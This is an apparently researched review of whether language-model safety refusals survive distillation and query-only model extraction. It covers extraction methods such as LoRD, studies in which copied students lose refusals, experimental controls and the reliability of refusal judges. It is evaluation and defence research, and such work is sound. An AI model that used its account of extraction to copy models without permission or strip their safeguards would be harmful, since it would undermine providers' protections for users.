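# Robustness of safety refusals to distillation and query-only model extraction

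## Background: refusals, and how a model is copied through its answers

A safety refusal is an answer in which a language model declines a request as harmful. Companies that sell access to their models rely on refusals to keep those models from helping with weapons, crimes or self-harm. But anyone who can send prompts to a model can also save its answers and train another model on them. Researchers call this training distillation, and they call the whole practice model extraction when it is done without permission. The copy often gains some of the original's abilities, but the evidence is mixed on whether it also refuses the requests the original refused.

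The teacher model supplies the answers, and the student model learns from them. The student is trained from a starting model, which may be a raw pretrained network that has only learned to continue text, or a finished assistant that already refuses. Much confusion about copied refusals comes from ignoring the starting model.

### How a model comes to refuse

Pretraining does not reliably teach a model to refuse requests, so developers add this behaviour in post-training. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, name two usual methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer human raters prefer, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

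*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a safety-training recipe from a group at OpenAI. The recipe begins with supervised examples. The researchers attach a written safety policy to a prompt, instruct a reasoning model to consult it, and record both the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. A judge model with access to the policy filters out the unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompt and train on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to reason as if the policy were still there.

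The model is then trained with reinforcement learning. In the older version, which OpenAI used for its model o3, the reward depended on whether the model correctly refused. In the newer version, which went into GPT-5, the reward is r = h × s, where s scores safety and h scores helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer to a dangerous request has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A bare apology is perfectly safe but has a low h, so its reward is also low. The model therefore gets the highest reward on a forbidden request by declining, giving a reason and offering a harmless alternative, and on a borderline request by giving only general information.

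How a teacher model handles sensitive requests affects copying because it changes what safe behaviour looks like in the collected text. A hard refusal is short and formulaic, so a simple search will find it. A boundary answer, which is a safe answer that discusses a sensitive request at length instead of plainly declining it, is much harder to pick out. Newer teachers produce boundary answers by design, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same move towards explanations and safer alternatives in post-training research generally.

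Some safeguards are outside the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI trained both to refuse, but warns that developers may have to add further safeguards to match the "system-level protections" around its hosted models. A typical protection is a filter, a separate program that reads the prompt or the answer and can block it. A student model can learn only from the filter's effect on the answers it is trained on. If the filter replaces a harmful answer with a stock refusal, and the collector keeps that refusal, the student may learn to imitate it.

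A hosted teacher combines a model with filters, while a student run on someone's own machine usually has no filters. Part of any gap between their refusal rates (the share of harmful test prompts each one declines) may therefore come from the missing filters rather than from training.

### One prompt, from teacher to student

Suppose someone sends the teacher the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" and gets back "Yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, and the gas inflates the dough." The collector stores the prompt and the answer as a pair. In training, the student reads the prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Say it gives "Yeast" a probability of 0.2. The training loss at that position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The training program adjusts the student's weights so that "Yeast" becomes a little more likely; at 0.3 the loss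 would be about 1.2. It does the same at each later position, always given the teacher's words so far, and then goes on to the next pair. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student minimises

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Response distillation means training a model on the text of a teacher's answers. It works with query-only access, the ability to send prompts and read answers. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, describe a copier with this access as having a limited number of queries and no view of the teacher's weights, gradients or training data.

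The older kind of distillation also uses the teacher's probability for every candidate token, perhaps 0.7 for "Yeast", 0.2 for "Bread" and the remainder spread over thousands of others. The student is trained to match the whole distribution. This could make a considerable difference for refusals. If a teacher would decline a borderline request six times in ten, the collected text contains just one answer, either a refusal or a compliant reply, and the student cannot learn from it how close the decision was. The token probabilities would carry some of that information.

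The pair in the bread example contains no refusal, and the loss has no term for safety, so nothing trains the student to decline harmful requests or to stop declining them. Benign-only distillation is response distillation on many thousands of such pairs, using only harmless prompts, so the training data contain few or no refusals. Its effect on the student's behaviour on harmful prompts has to be measured because it can't be inferred from the loss function.

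### With and without permission

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, separates authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation takes place inside one company, or under a permissive licence for an open model, often to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large model. Those doing it may have access to the teacher's internal activations and probabilities as well as its text. In adversarial distillation, the copier usually has only the outputs, obtained covertly or indirectly, and often breaks the provider's terms of use. The copy's capability depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

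The two differ in whether the distiller has permission. Technique does not reliably separate them, because authorised distillers may also train only on the teacher's inputs and outputs. The Forum concedes that each collection method it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. The moral language used about distillation is also disputed. The White House warned in April 2026 of "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, but LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, objects in a commentary that discussions of distillation often take for granted that it is theft.

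Writing about coding skills, the Forum claims that distilled models keep their source's abilities but learn "little, if any" of its safety training. Its brief gives no measurements to support this. The worry is reasonable when a copier collects only code, but the claim is a poor basis for judging any particular student model.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Did safety survive the copying?" can mean at least three things:

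1. Does the student inherit the teacher's refusals, by learning them from the teacher's outputs?
2. Does the student retain the refusals its starting model already made?
3. Does the student gain the teacher's skills?

Suppose a teacher declines 95 of 100 harmful prompts and a student copied from it declines 60. If the student started as a raw network that declined 5, it has learned to refuse, though imperfectly. If it started as an assistant that declined 90, the copying has reduced its refusals by a third. The score of 60 alone can't distinguish these cases. In the assistant's case, it also can't show whether the student kept those refusals from before the copying, learned them from the teacher, or some of each.

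*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made safety-trained students better at those tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. All of the experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged, so the drop in refusals may be larger or smaller when the whole model is trained.

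Findings are mixed on whether a student model inherits its teacher's traits. A student can pick up these traits even from data unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. König and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration with a teacher whose behaviour researchers had modified. But including refusals in the training data does not guarantee that the student will be safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a teacher's refusals became less safe.

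A student model can learn its teacher's skills without learning its refusals. When Jahan and Sun copied a medical model, the student imitated its teacher well on harmless questions but gave more harmful answers than either the teacher or the starting model. A developer who checks only skills would miss this, and König and colleagues note that evaluations of distilled models usually check only skills.

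### From copied classifiers to imitation chatbots

Model extraction is older than chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied classifiers that they had trained using the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. Those services returned a confidence value with each label, which for some models was enough to solve for the parameters. For example, in a logistic regression, the confidence p for an input x satisfies ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + β. With d input features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries generally give enough equations. The attacks on the live services took between 650 and 4,013 queries and produced copies that matched the originals on every input tested. Hiding the confidence values increased the number of queries needed by a factor of up to 100 but did not prevent copying.

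Three years later, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, used much the same method to copy language classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained model that Google had released publicly. They fine-tuned the public BERT on the service's answers. For a sentiment classifier with 93.1% accuracy, about $62 worth of queries made from Wikipedia text produced a copy with 91.4% accuracy. Queries made from random strings of words produced one with 90.1%. When the service returned only labels, without probabilities, the accuracy of the Wikipedia copy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

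One of their lesser results bears more directly on refusals. A copied question-answering model agreed closely with its original on the ordinary test set, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap between answers) of 86.6. On scrambled questions built the same way as the copier's own queries, agreement fell to 59.2. So a copy can closely match its original on an ordinary test set and still behave quite differently on other inputs, which for a chat model copied on harmless prompts include harmful prompts.

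These classifiers did not refuse requests. In 2023, developers began training open models on the answers of ChatGPT, which can refuse. Stanford's Alpaca was among the first, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, and Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All followed. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims by building imitators and found that they copied narrow skills well but broad ones hardly at all. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly ones that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test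 of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on 6,000 synthetic examples aimed at that test raised the score to 27.

The imitators did copy ChatGPT's style broadly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, raw LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues treated safety as part of style, writing that imitators "inherit the safety and toxicity style of the teacher model". The abstract of the conference version, published the next year as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), listed avoiding toxic outputs among the things imitation is useful for.

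The evidence supports less than that sentence claims. The models continued text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. Imitation models were less toxic than raw LLaMA, and more imitation data lowered toxicity further. The plotted scores run from roughly 0.84 to 0.92, where higher means less toxic. These scores don't measure how often a model refuses. A model can raise its score by declining, which is the paper's explanation for the result, but presumably also by adopting an assistant's polite tone. A courteous answer to a request for dangerous instructions would not look toxic to such a classifier.

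The starting model also matters. Raw LLaMA had no trained refusals, so the experiment could show a model inheriting them but not losing them. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) instead studied Gemma, Llama and Phi models that their developers had already tuned. A small amount of LoRA training on a non-adversarial dataset significantly altered the toxicity results, and models fine-tuned by community contributors deviated in ways that were hard to predict.

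This reduces the apparent conflict between the 2023 result and the Frontier Model Forum's "little, if any". The Forum describes a copier who collects mathematics, code and reasoning. Gudibande and colleagues used conversations from the general public, and they removed duplicates and non-English text but did not report removing refusals. Their students therefore probably saw ChatGPT decline some requests, which a student trained only on answers about bread would not have seen.

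## Designing a test of whether refusals survive copying

Anyone who tests whether refusals survive copying has to choose a teacher, a starting model, a set of prompts, a number of queries and a training method. Each choice can change the student's refusal rate. Published studies differ on all five, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

### The teacher and the starting model

The tester should first check that the teacher refuses the same harmful prompts that will later test the student. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* includes this check. Its teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered the 3,150 harmful prompts of MultiJail, a test set in ten languages, and a judge model marked 3.1% of the answers unsafe. The three students scored 12.5%, 5.0% and 5.7% before training, so each could become safer by imitating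 the teacher. In Jahan and Sun's test, a classifier marked the teacher's answers unsafe on 66% of the 50 prompts, so a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would fail just as often.

Researchers who have the teacher's weights can run a stronger test, which query-only access doesn't allow. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* describes steering, a way to raise or lower a model's tendency to refuse by a chosen amount without retraining it. A tester could steer one teacher by several different amounts, collect each version's answers to the same prompts, train a student on each set of answers, and check whether the students' refusal rates follow the teachers'. If they do, the teacher is very likely the cause, because nothing else has changed.

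A careful tester would run the test with both a raw starting model and a safety-trained one. Almost all the refusals in a copy built from a raw model are inherited from the model being copied, while a copy built from a safety-trained model also retains refusals from its earlier training. Many developers publish both versions of a model.

It is sometimes unclear whether a study used a base model or an instruction-tuned one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) describes its Llama and Mistral models as instruction-tuned, but links to checkpoints without "Instruct" in their names, the word both companies use to label tuned versions. If those were base models, a low rate of harmful answers before fine-tuning may mean that the model rambled rather than refused.

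### The prompts and the query budget

Harmless prompts test whether the student keeps its refusals while it learns something else, whereas harmful prompts, with the teacher's refusals among the answers, test whether it can learn to refuse. Results from one test therefore don't carry over to the other. In both tests, the tester should count the refusals in the collected answers, since an ordinary instruction dataset may contain some safety questions. Fraser and colleagues used versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two such datasets, that leave out those questions.

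The format of the prompts matters too. Most assistants expect a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* distilled a small Gemma model on Dolly with and without these markers, and tested each version on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. With the markers present at test time, the harmful-answer rate was 16% before training, 19% after training without markers and 51% after training with them.

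The student trained without markers gave harmful answers 41% of the time when the researchers also removed the markers from the test prompts, against 20% for the starting model. That training looks almost harmless in the figures above, which come from test prompts with markers. This fits the earlier finding in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) that ordinary fine-tuning reduces safety most on inputs formatted like the training data. Whoever runs a copied model chooses the format, so a test in only one format may miss most of the damage.

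A larger query budget gives the student more of the teacher's content, but usually also more training steps. Fraser and colleagues kept the data fixed at 14,624 pairs and went through it five times. With further passes, the harmful-answer rate either rose or stayed at its already elevated level. To isolate the effect of extra queries, a tester should therefore hold the number of steps constant. The size of the budget also matters when interpreting results. Jahan and Sun sent their teacher 48,000 prompts, while some extraction experiments use 16 or fewer. If a student still refuses after training on 16 answers, that is little evidence that one trained on thousands would.

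### The training objective and low-rank adaptation

The usual method extends the loss from the bread example to the whole collection. With N collected pairs of prompt xᵢ and answer yᵢ, the training program looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), for i = 1 to N.

Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so long answers count for more unless the program averages within each answer. Suppose a collection holds 950 answers of 300 tokens and 50 refusals of 12 tokens. Refusals make up 5% of the pairs but only about 0.2% of the tokens. Reporting only the share of pairs will overstate how much the student was trained on refusals.

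Most of these studies use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA.

Training changes only B and A and leaves W₀ frozen. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 trainable weights, about 0.8% as many as W₀. Setting BA to zero restores the starting model, so the untrained comparison doesn't need a separate copy of the model.

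LoRA freezes the original weights, but its update BA changes what the whole matrix computes, so the old refusals can still be lost. In the multilingual study, a Gemma student's harmful-answer rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% with LoRA and to 19.8% with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, so the loss isn't specific to LoRA. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times lower, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of LoRA.

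### Locality Reinforced Distillation

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that the supervised objective is a poor way to copy a model whose own training included reinforcement learning. Their alternative, LoRD, has the student write its own answers and uses the teacher's to steer the choice between them. It works as follows:

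1. The copier sends each prompt x to the teacher once and stores the answer, y_T.
2. A first update makes the teacher's answer more likely and an answer written by the student less likely.
3. The student as it stood before the update writes two new answers to each prompt. The program measures how much the update changed the log-probability of each. The answer that gained more becomes the positive example, y⁺, and the other becomes the negative, y⁻.
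4. If y⁺ is still too improbable and the update made it less likely by more than a set amount, the program uses y_T in its place.
5. The program updates the student again with these examples and returns to step 3, for 512 rounds in all.

The reasoning behind step 3 is that an answer which became likelier as the student moved towards the teacher probably resembles what the teacher would write. The loss for one prompt, before a final rescaling to between 0 and 1, is

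log[p(y⁻ | x) / p(y⁺ | x)] + clip(log[p(y⁻ | x) / p(y_T | x)]).

Minimising the first term trains the student to favour its better attempt over its worse one. The second term moves the student towards the teacher's actual answer, and the clip limits how strongly it does so.

Liang and colleagues claim that this procedure is consistent with how developers align models, because reinforcement learning from human feedback also widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer. The losses are similar in form, but in human feedback people choose the better answer and can prefer a refusal because the request is dangerous, whereas LoRD chooses based on shifts in the student's own probabilities. They also argue that, with enough samples, LoRD and supervised training would end at the same distribution. If so, LoRD might learn the teacher's refusals sooner, but it wouldn't learn any that supervised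 training couldn't eventually learn.

The claim that LoRD needs fewer queries rests on a similar idea. Supervised training would need many possible answers to each prompt, whereas LoRD needs only one from the teacher because the student explores the others. Liang and colleagues report 87% fewer queries on PiQA, a test in which a model picks the more sensible of two everyday solutions. With 64 queries, the student's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 76.0% under supervised training and to 78.5% under LoRD, while the teacher scored 82.8%. On summarisation, they found no statistical difference between the methods. They didn't test whether LoRD saves queries when copying refusals.

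They also didn't measure refusals. They ran the students on prompts from two safety datasets, DiaSafety and SafeRLHF, and scored the answers with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. On DiaSafety, the toxicity score fell from 14.2 to 8.3 with supervised training and to 6.5 with LoRD. On SafeRLHF, LoRD also gave the lowest toxicity but did slightly worse than the untrained student on profanity and severe toxicity. Like the scores of the 2023 imitation chatbots, these can improve without a single refusal. The results also include no score for the teacher, and although the paper calls the student "pre-trained", its list of checkpoints links to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model Meta had already tuned. So the experiment can't show whether the students inherited refusals from the teacher, retained them from earlier tuning or only became more polite.

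### Four runs to find the cause

Even a well-measured fall in refusals doesn't show that the teacher caused it, because fine-tuning on harmless data can lower refusals whoever wrote the answers. Four runs with the same starting model, prompts and training settings can separate the causes:

| Run | Answers used in training | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | None | The refusals present at the start |
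| Own answers | The student's own | The effect of the training procedure |
| Human answers | Written by people | The effect of learning from unfamiliar text |
| Teacher answers | Collected from the teacher | The effect of this teacher in particular |

In a hypothetical test, a student refuses 80% of harmful prompts before training and 40% after training on a teacher's answers. When trained instead on human answers to the same prompts, it refuses 45%, a drop of 35 points, so the tester can attribute only 5 of the 40 points lost to the teacher. If training on its own answers leaves the student at 76%, the training procedure accounts for 4 of those 35 points and the unfamiliar text for the other 31.

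Even the 5-point difference may be noise. With 440 test prompts, the number in the basic SORRY-Bench set, a difference between 40% and 45% has a standard error of about 3.3 points if the two scores are independent. Random seeds add more variation. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same data five times, changing only the seed, and after four passes over the data its harmful-answer rate ranged from 73% to 82%. A tester would need to repeat each run with several seeds before attributing a 5-point difference to the teacher.

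The own-answers run works as a control for a mathematical reason. If the student draws answers from its own distribution, the average gradient of the loss is zero at the start:

Σ_y p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = ∇Σ_y p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

A model's own answers therefore push its weights in no consistent direction. Some drift still occurs, because the sample is finite, training repeats it, and common sampling settings favour likely words. Fraser and colleagues found that training Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions led to far fewer harmful responses than training it on the datasets' answers. With Dolly, the student became safer after one pass but ended slightly less safe than it began. They conclude that the loss of safety comes mostly from new content, with little of it due to the mechanics of fine-tuning.

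They call the answers in both datasets human-written, but Alpaca's came from an OpenAI model. One of their runs therefore resembles training on human answers, and the other resembles training on a teacher's answers. Because the two runs used different questions, they don't show which source did more harm.

The prompt-template study is closer to the full design. It compares the untrained student with one trained on Dolly's human-written answers and one distilled from a larger model on the same prompts. These are its harmful-answer rates, in per cent, with the chat template used throughout. HarmBench is a second set of harmful requests.

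| Student | Test | Untrained | Human answers | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, training on human answers alone weakened refusals as much as distillation did. Comparing only the untrained and distilled models would have made the teacher seem responsible for the whole loss. Llama on HarmBench is the main exception, with 17 of the 28 lost points appearing only under distillation. That figure should be treated with caution because the same student scored anywhere from 11% to 40% depending on the teacher's and student's prompt formats. The distilled students also trained on an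 equal mix of the human answers and the teacher's token probabilities, so this wasn't response distillation.

The multilingual study compared its distilled students only with the untrained ones. Neither it nor Jahan and Sun's study trained a student on human answers or on the student's own answers to the same prompts. Both studies can therefore show that students became less safe, but not how much of that change would have occurred with answers from another source.

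LoRD needs its own version of the control because it already trains on text the student generates. The natural choice is to run the same algorithm with a human answer in place of y_T.

### Faults that make a result unreadable

Some faults can spoil an experiment even when all four runs are present.

- The runs differ in more than who wrote the answers. If people wrote 60 tokens per answer and the teacher wrote 300, the teacher's student also got five times as much text to learn from. Token counts for each run will show this.
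- The starting score leaves no room to move. The untrained Gemma student gave no harmful answers at all on AdvBench, another common test, so even a perfect teacher couldn't have improved it there. A starting score close to 0% or 100% is the warning sign.
- The student is too weak to do harm. Before training, the multilingual study's judge marked 87% of Qwen3-8B's Swahili answers invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. Training cut the invalid share by about ten points, and unsafe answers rose by about as much. Testers can catch this by reporting invalid answers separately from refusals.
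- The result rests on one training run. In the same study, the Llama student's harmful-answer rate rose by 1.4 points in the run shown, but across seeds the change was not statistically significant. A single figure with no spread should make a reader suspicious.
- Test prompts, or close paraphrases of them, appear in the training data. The student then refuses almost everything on the topics it trained on and much less on new ones. A test set with some unfamiliar topics or languages exposes the gap.
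- The scores mix units. In the prompt-template study, Llama's harmful-answer rate on JailbreakBench seems to fall from 7.25% to 0.04% after training on human answers. The second number is probably a fraction, meaning 4%. An isolated value near zero in a column of percentages is worth checking against the raw counts.

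## Measuring the refusals that remain, overall and by type of harm

The tester calculates three rates from the several hundred answers each model gives. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines. The harmful-answer rate is the share of those same prompts whose answer a judge marks as harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines, and it requires a separate set of prompts, such as the 250 safe ones in XSTest. A student that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, and only the over-refusal rate would show that it was useless.

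### How refusals and harmful answers come apart

Suppose someone asks a student model for help forging a prescription. The model might write a paragraph on why forgery is dangerous and then explain how to do it. Software that looks for apologetic phrases would probably count this as a refusal, even though the user got what they wanted. A weaker student model might agree to help but give an answer too muddled to be useful, so it would do little harm despite not refusing.

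*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a written rule that counts an answer as a refusal if the model turns down the main thing the user asked for, whether openly or by implication. The rule does not count an attempt with warnings attached or a report that the request is impossible.

Published definitions of a harmful answer disagree about answers that try to comply but wouldn't work. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted an answer as harmful if the model showed intent to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires a harmful answer to be unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for it. The first definition measures willingness to comply, while the second comes closer to measuring danger. The choice matters for copied models because distillation also transfers skills. A base model may be willing to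 comply but unable to give a useful answer. If distillation makes it competent, its harmful-answer rate rises under the second definition even if it still refuses everything it refused before.

The refusal rate and the rate of harmful answers can lead to opposite conclusions about a model's safety. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent five models 370 harmful requests in several wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 71.4% of the English originals and gave usable harmful content in 14.9% of cases. When the same requests were in Chinese, it declined fewer of them (58.6%) but also gave usable harmful content less often (7.8%). The researchers cut every answer off at 256 tokens, which may have ended some of them before they became useful.

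Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, found a similar gap with requests to design toxic proteins. They ran the output of 32 models through software that predicts whether a protein is plausible and toxic. Ten models refused nothing, but the share of their answers flagged as harmful ranged from 0% to 24.4%, largely because some were much better at biology. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet their harmful shares were almost equal, at 24.1% and 24.4%. However, the five models that refused more than 90% of the requests all had harmful shares of 1.1% or less. The software's predictions were not checked with laboratory tests.

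Some answers, such as requests for clarification, fit neither label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) marks these as ambiguous and keeps them in the denominator. Dropping them would raise both rates and hide that a student had become incoherent.

### The evaluation-consistency study

Fraser and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how far a tester can trust such scores after fine-tuning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on Dolly and on Alpaca, with five random seeds each, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which produced 100 checkpoints. Training Llama on its own answers added another 50. They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, and at 0.7, where it samples.

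The widest spread observed between seeds was nine points, from 73% to 82%. Scores also varied across five tests of a single checkpoint at temperature 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for untouched ones. One fine-tuned Llama scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. A student therefore probably needs more repeated tests than its starting model. Sampling at 0.7 also raised Llama's average score but made no discernible difference to Mistral's.

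The paper calls this score "harmfulness", but the benchmark's judge checks only whether an answer fulfils the request, so the score is close to one minus the refusal rate. To find out what the score misses, Fraser and colleagues took the hate speech answers that the judge had marked as fulfilling the request and measured their toxicity on Perspective API's scale from 0 to 1. These included the Llama and Mistral students' answers to a request for insults to use on a relative. The Llama student's answer was a vague sentence about the economy, with a toxicity of 0.04, while the Mistral student's was a list of abuse that scored 0.90.

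They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface. The fine-tuned model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original, but some of its answers were more toxic, including a death threat of a kind they had not seen from the original. This supports their conclusion that "refusal testing is not enough", although they measured toxicity in only five of the benchmark's 44 categories.

### Phrase matching, classifiers and model judges

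*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes the three usual ways to detect refusals: searching for stock phrases, running a classifier trained for the purpose, and asking a general language model.

Phrase matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Its labels matched the human consensus on 90.0% of XSTest answers, compared with 96.3% for the WildGuard classifier, according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). It did much worse on harmful prompts. Zhou and colleagues' phrase detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the softer refusals.

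Phrase matching may also overstate how many refusals a student gains over its starting model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal in Gemma models with phrase matching and with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. For the raw model, phrase matching found a rate of 0.4% and the classifier found 3.2%. For fine-tuned models, phrase matching usually found more over-refusal than the classifier did. The paper attributes this to raw models not reliably using stock wording when they decline. If so, a raw model trained on a teacher's formulaic apologies would appear to gain more refusals than it did.

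Yang and colleagues compared all three methods on one benchmark. Each harmful prompt comes with four harmful answers and several harmless ones, and a method succeeds on a prompt only if it rates all four harmful answers above a given harmless one. The table gives each method's success rate across prompts, with ties counted as half a success in the last column only. An "empty promise" is an answer like "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide after it.

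| Method | Plain refusal | Redirection to something safe | Empty promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list (GCG) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Classifier (LlamaGuard-4) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Classifier (GPTFuzzer) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Model judge (JailbreakBench) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Model judge (StrongReject) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1 recall) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Phrase lists do worst on redirections, which closely resemble the boundary answers that newer teachers write. The model judges recognise safe answers well but overrate the harmfulness of empty promises. One gave them an average of 0.96 out of 1, although it was instructed to treat them as safe. ROUGE, an old measure of shared words, scored highest, but it needs a known harmful answer to each prompt for comparison. Unaligned models wrote most of those reference answers and half of the harmful answers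 under test, which may have inflated its score. The all-four rule is also strict, so a score of 0.53 doesn't mean that a classifier mislabels half of all answers.

Several teams report that good model judges come close to human labels. Zhou and colleagues used Claude as the judge, and none of their five models came from it. On 185 answers, its agreement with a human annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.86 for harm and 0.91 for refusal. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched the human label on 95 of 100 answers. Other judges do far worse. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a small Gemma model to find refusals, and human annotators who reread 500 of the refusals it found judged that 27.2% contained a substantive answer.

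*A Coin Flip for Safety* claims, based on 6,642 human labels, that safety judges perform close to chance on answers to adversarial prompts. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on those of a large Gemma model. But the annotators labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. "Close to chance" is therefore fair for those hard cases but too pessimistic for a whole test set. The difference between Llama and Gemma is more worrying for anyone comparing a student model with its teacher, because it means the same judge can err at different rates on the two.

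Changing the judge's instructions may not help much. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the safety definition differed from their own assumptions.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, simple algebra removes the average error. Say the true share of harmful answers is t. The judge flags a fraction TPR of the harmful answers (its true-positive rate) and a fraction FPR of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate), so

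observed rate = t × TPR + (1 − t) × FPR.

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the judge marks 30% of answers as harmful, catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the true rate of harmful answers is (30 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 25%. Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes the judge flags a larger share of harmful answers than of harmless ones.

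The two error rates have to come from answers that people have labelled. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on audio-language models, compares its judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 answers that people called unsafe and 43 of the 314 they called safe, so its TPR was 98.4% and its FPR 13.7%. If that judge flagged 30% of a set of answers, the true unsafe rate would be about 19%.

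An uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the crossover comes where the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 50% for the first judge above and about 89% for the second. These errors usually make the damage from copying look smaller than it is. If a student's true rate rose from 10% to 80%, the rate measured with the first judge would rise from 18% to 74%.

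The correction also widens the margin of error. With n test prompts, m₁ answers that people labelled harmful and m₀ that they labelled harmless, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

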